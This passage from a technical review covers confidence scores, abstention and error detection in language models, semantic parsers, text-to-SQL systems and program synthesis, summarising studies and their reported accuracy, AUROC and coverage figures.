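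The two cases keep their order, so log-probability can still rank them. But a threshold of −0.3 would reject the first answer before this training, when it scores −0.51, and accept it afterwards, when it scores −0.09, so builders need to set the threshold again after every phase of training. The order can also change if the reward depends on style, because an answer may then become more probable for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

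Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, measured how well token probabilities rank the outputs of post-trained models. They averaged the scores of the generated tokens over windows of eight tokens to find hallucinated passages. Six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families wrote summaries, answers and descriptions from supplied documents, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the document did not support it. The AUROC averaged 0.598 and ranged from 0.523 to 0.676 across the models. In ten further tests, where models answered questions from memory, it averaged 0.538.

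The study tested all these models only after post-training, so it does not show how much of the weakness post-training caused. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. Mapping stated probabilities to observed frequencies can restore calibration, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged if the scores stay in the same order.

Post-training also makes it harder to decide what counts as in-distribution for a general-purpose model. Before post-training, the model's probabilities estimate how often one text follows another in a single large collection. Afterwards, they combine those frequencies with rewards, as in the formula above, and no longer describe any collection. Builders can instead set a threshold using examples from the intended application, but it then applies only to that application.

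### Stopping partway through an answer

Language models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they give an answer. A check at the end can withhold a wrong answer, but by then the system has already spent the computation. Davidov and colleagues therefore check after every token. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far:

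V(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = P(final answer is right | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

The system stops when V falls below r⊥, the value of abstaining, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. For example, if handing the question to a person is worth 0.3, the system continues when V is 0.6 or 0.4 and stops when V drops to 0.25.

If V is known exactly, this rule does at least as well on average as letting the model finish every answer, because it stops only when continuing is worth less than r⊥, the value of abstaining. It also does at least as well as a decision based only on the question, because it makes the same decision at the start and can still stop later.

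But the rule can do worse than waiting until a fixed point. Suppose V starts at 0.28 and after 20 tokens is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.06. The rule abstains immediately and gets 0.3. A system that waits for 20 tokens continues if V is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.06, so it averages 0.4. The rule has an advantage over waiting if answers that start badly rarely recover.

In practice, the system has to estimate V. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network on the language model's hidden states, using complete solutions labelled right or wrong. Every point in a solution receives the label of its final answer. They tested this on competition-level mathematics problems with two models:

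| Share of answers that were right | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 16% | 43% |
| Abstaining on 90%, best method that decides from the question | 34% | 69% |
| Abstaining on 90%, best method that decides at token 100 | 33% | 75% |
| Abstaining on 90%, checking at every token | 64% | 91% |

The accuracy is high because the system answers so few problems. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3-mini would solve about 160 if it answered them all. When it abstains on 90% of them, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, so the system also withholds about 96 correct answers.

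Checking at every token saved somewhat less computation than deciding from the question alone, because the model writes part of an answer before the system stops it. At 90% abstention, it saved 92% to 95% as much. The researchers set the threshold from a quantile of held-out scores, and the actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

None of the methods they compared used the log-probability of the partial answer, so the experiment does not show how well it would have worked. Bar-Shalom and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with LEMON, a monitor that combines token probabilities with attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They designed it to work on language models not used to train it. On the six models above, each left out of training in turn, LEMON reached an average AUROC of 0.694, compared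 with 0.598 for token probability alone. The same version without token probabilities reached 0.656, so the probabilities add some information.

LEMON stops the generator when a hallucination seems likely and shows the user only the text before that point. The hallucination rate of the text shown to users, averaged over the range of thresholds, was 8.9% with LEMON's score and 12.3% with token probability. When Llama 2 13B answered questions from supplied documents, LEMON could reduce the hallucination rate by over 43% while showing 90% of the text and leaving 73% of the answers complete. Monitoring this model added 6% to 8% to the generation time.

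Stopping at the first doubtful passage also discards everything that would have followed, and withholding the whole answer discards even more. Suppose an answer contains 30 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right. The whole answer has only a 40% chance of being free of errors, so a system meant to give only error-free answers should reject most of them, even though almost every claim is correct.

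*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a system that instead makes doubtful claims less precise. The system splits an answer into single claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. For example, if the model's confidence in the exact day of Amelia Earhart's birth is too low, the answer can give only the month and year.

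Across five language models and two sets of factual questions, this method gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting the doubtful claims. It mainly uses confidence the model states in words. Log-probability is harder to apply to single claims, because a claim may be improbable only because the model could have worded it differently or made another true claim first.

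## Withholding programs, database queries and answers

If a program with one wrong argument is accepted and executed, it can book the wrong meeting or delete the wrong file, whereas a slightly vague summary may still be useful. Researchers can also grade programs more exactly than summaries, by comparing the program, or the result of running it, with a correct one.

Semantic parsing translates an ordinary sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, such as a program. For example, a parser can turn "email me if the window opens" into a rule with a trigger and an action. Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing for databases. The generator receives a question and a description of the database's tables, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The system runs the query and shows the result, so the user may never see the query.

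Suppose a hospital employee asks how many patients were admitted in March, and the generated query counts patients discharged in March. The query runs and returns a plausible number. One wrong token can change what a program does, and the mean log-probability can still be high, as in the wrong-dose example. Several studies of parsers therefore score the whole output by its least certain token.

### Predicting a parser's mistakes

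In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) trained a second model to predict how good a parser's output is. They used IFTTT, a dataset of if-this-then-that rules with user-written descriptions, and DJANGO, a dataset of lines of Python code with English descriptions. The parsers were far from reliable. Their F1 score on IFTTT, which gives credit for partly correct rules, was 50.1%, and 53.7% of their outputs on DJANGO were exact matches.

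The second model, a set of decision trees, received measures of three kinds of uncertainty:

| Source of uncertainty | Measures |
|---|---|
| The parser | variation in the output's probability over 30 runs with random changes to the network; the log-probability, its mean and the lowest token probability |
| Unfamiliar input | the input's probability under a language model of the training data; the number of unknown words |
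| Ambiguous input | variation in probability among the ten best candidates; the entropy of the output |

Dong and colleagues trained it on held-out examples, for the same reason that builders should not set a threshold from training scores. They then measured Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and quality, which is 1 if the two rank the outputs identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

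| Confidence score | IFTTT | DJANGO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output | 0.477 | 0.694 |
| Learned model | 0.625 | 0.793 |
| Learned model without parser measures | 0.595 | 0.759 |
| Learned model without unfamiliar-input measures | 0.610 | 0.787 |
| Learned model without ambiguity measures | 0.608 | 0.785 |

The learned model was clearly better than the output's probability. However, used alone, the variation over runs with parts of the network switched off had a correlation of 0.59 on IFTTT and 0.76 on DJANGO. A builder who can run the network 30 times per input could therefore get most of the improvement without any graded examples. The joint probability ranked outputs better than the mean log-probability on both datasets, probably because the mean dilutes the effect of a single low-probability token.

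Removing the measures of unfamiliar input made the least difference. Dong and colleagues attribute this to most of the test data coming from the same domain as the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about OOD inputs.

They also traced the uncertainty of each output token back through the network to the input words. To check this method, they added noise to one input word at a time and recorded which words made the output's probability vary most. On average, about 79% of the four words that the method ranked highest were also among the four most sensitive to noise. A system could use this ranking to ask the user about a particular word instead of rejecting the whole request.

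### Asking the user about doubtful programs

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, studied alternatives to discarding doubtful programs. In an earlier benchmark, they had found that some semantic parsers were well calibrated, especially on requests to digital assistants. They trained one of these parsers, MISO, on SMCalFlow, a collection of dialogues with a digital assistant. MISO predicts a program's functions and arguments but not its parentheses, and its confidence in a program is the program's lowest token probability.

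They chose a threshold of 0.40 by tuning on the validation set. A system can reject any program that scores below it. Their alternative, DidYouMean, uses a second network to turn the program back into an English request, then shows that request to the user for confirmation. If the user confirms it, the system can either run the original program or parse the new wording, which may be free of typos and unusual phrasing.

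The test used 100 programs with a confidence below 0.6. Three paid annotators judged each English description, and the majority decided whether to accept it.

| System | Programs executed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Threshold of 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| User confirms, original program runs | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| User confirms, system parses the new wording | 68 | 40 | 28 |

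The threshold reduced the number of wrong programs executed by 76%, from 67 to 16, but it also rejected 17 of the 33 right ones. With confirmation and a new parse, the system executed more right programs than the parser had originally produced, but also 12 more wrong ones than with the threshold. Which method is better depends on how harmful an error would be, and a robot's wrong movement may be impossible to undo, unlike most wrong calendar entries.

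These percentages do not describe ordinary use. The researchers drew ten programs from each of ten equally wide confidence ranges between 0 and 0.6, so about a third had to score above 0.40. The 32% coverage is almost entirely a result of this sampling. In ordinary use, many more programs would probably score above 0.6, and coverage would be higher.

Annotators accepted 31 of the 33 right programs, but also 37 of the 67 wrong ones. One reason is that the description can hide the error. Two slightly different programs may produce equivalent English sentences, and the network that writes the descriptions can make mistakes. User confirmation is therefore a weak safeguard when the user sees only a paraphrase.

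Offering a choice did not help much. In a second experiment, annotators picked the best of up to ten descriptions or rewrote the request. In the 93 cases where they picked one, they corrected 5 wrong programs and replaced 4 right ones with wrong ones. Most of the harm occurred at medium confidence, where several descriptions looked like paraphrases of one another.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also simulated an annotator who supplied the correct token whenever a token's probability fell below a threshold, after which the parser continued generating. Raising the threshold increased both accuracy and the number of interventions. The simulated annotator never made mistakes, so a real one would probably improve accuracy less.

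### New combinations of familiar parts

A parser's training data may contain every word in a request and every function in the correct program, but not the combination. For example, the SCAN dataset pairs commands with sequences of actions, and one version of its training data contains "jump" by itself and "run twice", but never "jump twice". Standard networks fail almost completely on such commands. Since each part is familiar, one might expect each output token to look ordinary and the output's log-probability to stay high.

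Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, found that a generator's log-probability usually falls on new combinations of familiar parts. They trained transformers and GRUs, an older type of network, on SCAN and on CFQ, which pairs questions with database queries. They used the summed log-probability to distinguish new combinations from fresh examples of familiar ones.

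| New material | Right, transformer | AUROC, transformer | Right, GRU | AUROC, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.4% | 0.995 | 0.2% | 0.859 |
| "Turn left" in new combinations | 90.0% | 0.825 | 62.8% | 0.816 |
| Longer sequences | 0.0% | 0.884 | 12.1% | 0.977 |
| New combinations of phrases, SCAN | 1.7% | 0.915 | 20.9% | 0.912 |
| New combinations of phrases, CFQ | 17.0% | 0.915 | 9.4% | 0.919 |

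The transformer's lowest AUROC was on "turn left", where it was right 90% of the time, so accepting most of these commands would do little harm, as with the legal texts in translation. The result for longer sequences is more troubling, because the transformer got every output wrong, yet the AUROC was only 0.884.

The transformer did worse partly because it tended to write outputs that were too short, and a short output has fewer terms in its sum. But length does not explain the whole gap, because the GRU also did better (0.936 against 0.798) with the average entropy per token, which does not grow with length.

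Even a high AUROC can involve many false rejections. With the transformer on CFQ, a threshold that caught 90% of the new combinations also rejected 21% of the familiar questions. The parser answers nearly all familiar questions correctly, so almost all of these rejections would discard a correct query. Averaging the probabilities of five transformers cut this rate to 10.5%, but required training and running five networks. Combining three transformers with three GRUs reduced it further, to 6.9%.

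Both datasets consist of artificial language with strict rules, and accuracy on familiar examples was close to 100%. The log-probability scores for those examples therefore probably clustered near zero, which makes a drop easy to see. Natural requests are more varied, and if a parser is often unsure about familiar ones, a low score would be a weaker sign that a request is unfamiliar.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed millions of arithmetic programs with up to six operations and trained transformers to reconstruct a program from 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. Performance fell by over 30% when the correct program's structure lay outside the region covered by training. More computation helped, but each further gain required multiplying the amount used. They did not test confidence scores, which are hardly necessary in this task because a system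 can run each proposed program on the 1,000 inputs and compare the results with the given outputs.

### Database queries under shift

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested whether the score can find the wrong queries among inputs that are all shifted. This is a harder use of the score than separating shifted inputs from familiar ones, which Lukovnikov and colleagues tested.

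The study covered two sizes of T5, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and a system based on GPT-4. Three of its four tests used PAUQ, a corrected version of the widely used Spider dataset. They required the models to handle new databases, new query structures or longer queries than in training. The fourth used EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records that includes some the database cannot answer.

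For T5 and Llama, the score was the highest entropy of any token's distribution. GPT-4 did not provide the full distributions, so the researchers used the mean log-probability instead. They then compared three ways of deciding which queries to reject:

| Decision rule | Share of wrong queries caught | Share of rejections that discard a right query | Right queries returned, as a share of requests |
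|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 79.8% | 36.4% | 25.1% |
| Logistic regression | 87.3% | 46.9% | 14.5% |
| Threshold | 87.2% | 47.1% | 14.3% |

These are averages over all models and tests. Logistic regression on a single score is itself a threshold, so the last two rows are nearly the same, as expected. The Gaussian mixture fits one bell curve to the scores of correct queries and another to the scores of incorrect ones. It rejected fewer queries. Much of its advantage may come from where it places the boundary rather than from better information about errors.

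A system that catches 80% of the errors can still be rather unreliable. Suppose 500 of 1,000 queries are wrong. At the mixture's average rates, the system rejects 400 of the wrong queries and about 229 of the right ones. It returns the other 100 wrong queries and about 271 right ones, so the selective risk is 27%. Somov and Tutubalina report that under the three PAUQ shifts, users received only one or two right queries for every five requests.

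The researchers fitted the decision rules on half of the shifted data and tested them on the other half, so a builder without examples of the shift would probably get worse results. New query structures and longer queries were the hardest cases. Similar changes were mostly detectable on SCAN, but there the score only had to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

The system worked much better on EHRSQL, where the databases and query structures changed less. With some models, only about 10% of rejections discarded a correct query. Unanswerable questions were easier to catch than wrong queries for answerable ones. The models often assigned high confidence to these wrong queries, though the larger T5 detected them well too.

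Somov and Tutubalina found no clear relation between a model's confidence in a wrong query and the query's complexity, measured by its length and the number of tables and columns it mentions. They had expected confidence to fall as complexity rose. They also adjusted the scores to match observed success rates, which improved calibration for every model on average, but the scores remained poorly calibrated on the three PAUQ tests.

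### Questions from mixed sources

A question-answering system may receive familiar and unfamiliar questions through the same interface and must use one threshold for both. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. BERT answered by selecting a span of words from the passage, so the largest softmax probability is the probability of the whole answer, not a product over generated tokens.

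BERT was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of questions from the other sources. Its probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it did not. A threshold can't separate these answers because their probabilities are the same. Keeping overall accuracy high therefore requires a higher threshold, which also withholds many correct answers to SQuAD questions.

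The researchers' remedy was a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right. Theirs used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on a mixture with a different unfamiliar dataset. The table averages all 20 pairings:

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
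|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same score, BERT also trained on known OOD questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known OOD questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the best calibrator answered about 790 more of 10,000 questions than the plain threshold did. Over two thirds of this gain came from the calibrator itself, and the rest from the known OOD questions. It still fell far short of a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

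The calibrator still needed BERT's own probabilities, and without them its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6%. Without the passage length it fell to 51.7%, probably because typical lengths differ between sources, which helps the calibrator identify unfamiliar sources. Averaging BERT's probabilities over 30 runs with parts of the network switched off did slightly better than the calibrator, at 57.5%, and combining the two methods reached 60.0%.

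The known OOD questions helped most when they resembled the unknown ones. Two datasets were built from web snippets, and each helped when the other was the unknown source. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If examples from the new source are available, training the question-answering model on them is better than using them for a calibrator.

Varshney and colleagues found less benefit from calibrators and other alternatives to the largest softmax probability. On unfamiliar data, these alternatives barely reduced the average error rate over all levels of coverage, and on adversarial examples they all did worse than that baseline. Repeated runs raised the average error rate by over 1.7 percentage points on adversarial pairs of duplicate sentences. A calibrator given the full text did considerably worse than simple ones that used probabilities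 and lengths.

The two studies' results probably differ because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators on familiar data only, and tested familiar and unfamiliar datasets separately. Kamath and colleagues also found almost no gain when all the questions came from one kind of source. A calibrator is most useful when questions come from a mix of sources, because it can then lower its confidence for one group relative to another.

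The studies' results on unanswerable questions also seem to conflict. Kamath and colleagues used confidence to recognize such questions in a later version of SQuAD. The largest softmax probability gave an overall score of 53.1% and the calibrator 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common option. Unanswerable questions in that dataset closely resemble answerable ones. Those in EHRSQL may ask for information that the database does not contain, so their unfamiliar content is more likely to lower the model's confidence. A confidence score probably detects unanswerable questions better when they differ more from the training questions.

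### Execution and tests as independent checks

A system can check a program or database query by running it, which it cannot do with a summary or translation. For example, a database returns an error if a query mentions a nonexistent column. Like the Neural Rewriting System's exact-match check, this check does not depend on the generator's probabilities, so it can catch mistakes even when the generator gave them a high probability.

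A query that runs can still answer the wrong question, as with the patients discharged in March. Comparing its result with that of a correct query can also miss the error, because the two results count as equal if both are empty. Somov and Tutubalina chose PAUQ partly because its corrections had reduced the number of queries with empty results from 1,665 to 231.

Tests provide stronger evidence because they specify what the program should do. In normal use, however, nobody has written tests for each new request. Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, therefore had the language model write them. For each programming problem, their system works as follows:

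1. The model writes 100 candidate programs.
2. From the same description, it separately writes tests. Some give an input and the expected output, and others state a relation, such as "the output list has the same length as the input list".
3. The system runs every program on the tests.
4. A small trained model estimates each program's chance of being right from the share of tests it passes, the number of other programs that behave identically, and its mean log-probability.
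5. The system rejects programs below a threshold and ranks the rest. If none are left, it abstains.

The researchers used OpenAI's Codex models, which are much weaker than current ones, and two sets of short Python problems. They measured precision, the share of answered problems where the top-ranked program was correct, and recall, the share of solvable problems that the system answered with a correct top-ranked program. A problem was solvable if at least one of its 100 candidate programs was correct.

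On HumanEval, the larger Codex model reached 90% precision with a recall of 90.7%. A stricter threshold gave 100% precision with a recall of 44.4%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model gave roughly 67 answers at that threshold, all correct. Even if the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%.

On the other set, MBPP, recall at 90% precision was only 43%. The descriptions in HumanEval sometimes include example inputs and outputs, which provide some tests, while those in MBPP do not. Recall also depends on the quality of the model. With the smaller Codex model, it was 28% on HumanEval and 18% on MBPP at the same precision.

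The trained estimates were also much better calibrated than the model's raw probabilities. The paper does not report precision and recall for log-probability alone, so it does not show how much the tests add to a simple log-probability threshold. On HumanEval with the larger model, recall at 90% precision was 83% using only the tests with expected outputs and 27% using only the relations.

Tests written by a model are only partly independent of the programs it writes. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, meaning that any value that occurs twice should disappear entirely. If the model thinks the function should keep one copy of each value, most of its programs and tests will share that mistake, so the wrong programs will pass the tests. A test written by the user or an example in the original request would reveal the misunderstanding.

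Running a program to check it also has drawbacks. Generating 100 programs and a set of tests takes far more computation than reading the log-probability of a single output, and the code has to run in an isolated environment in case it is harmful. A query that only reads a database is usually safe to try, but a command to send an email or move a robot takes effect when it runs. Unless the builders have a realistic simulation, they can only check such a command before running it.

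When a system rejects queries that fail to run and also applies a log-probability threshold, its builders should measure how many additional errors the threshold catches. Suppose 100 queries are wrong and 40 of them fail to run. If the threshold catches 60 of the 100, but 35 of those also fail to run, it adds only 25. That leaves 35 wrong queries that run without an error and score above the threshold.
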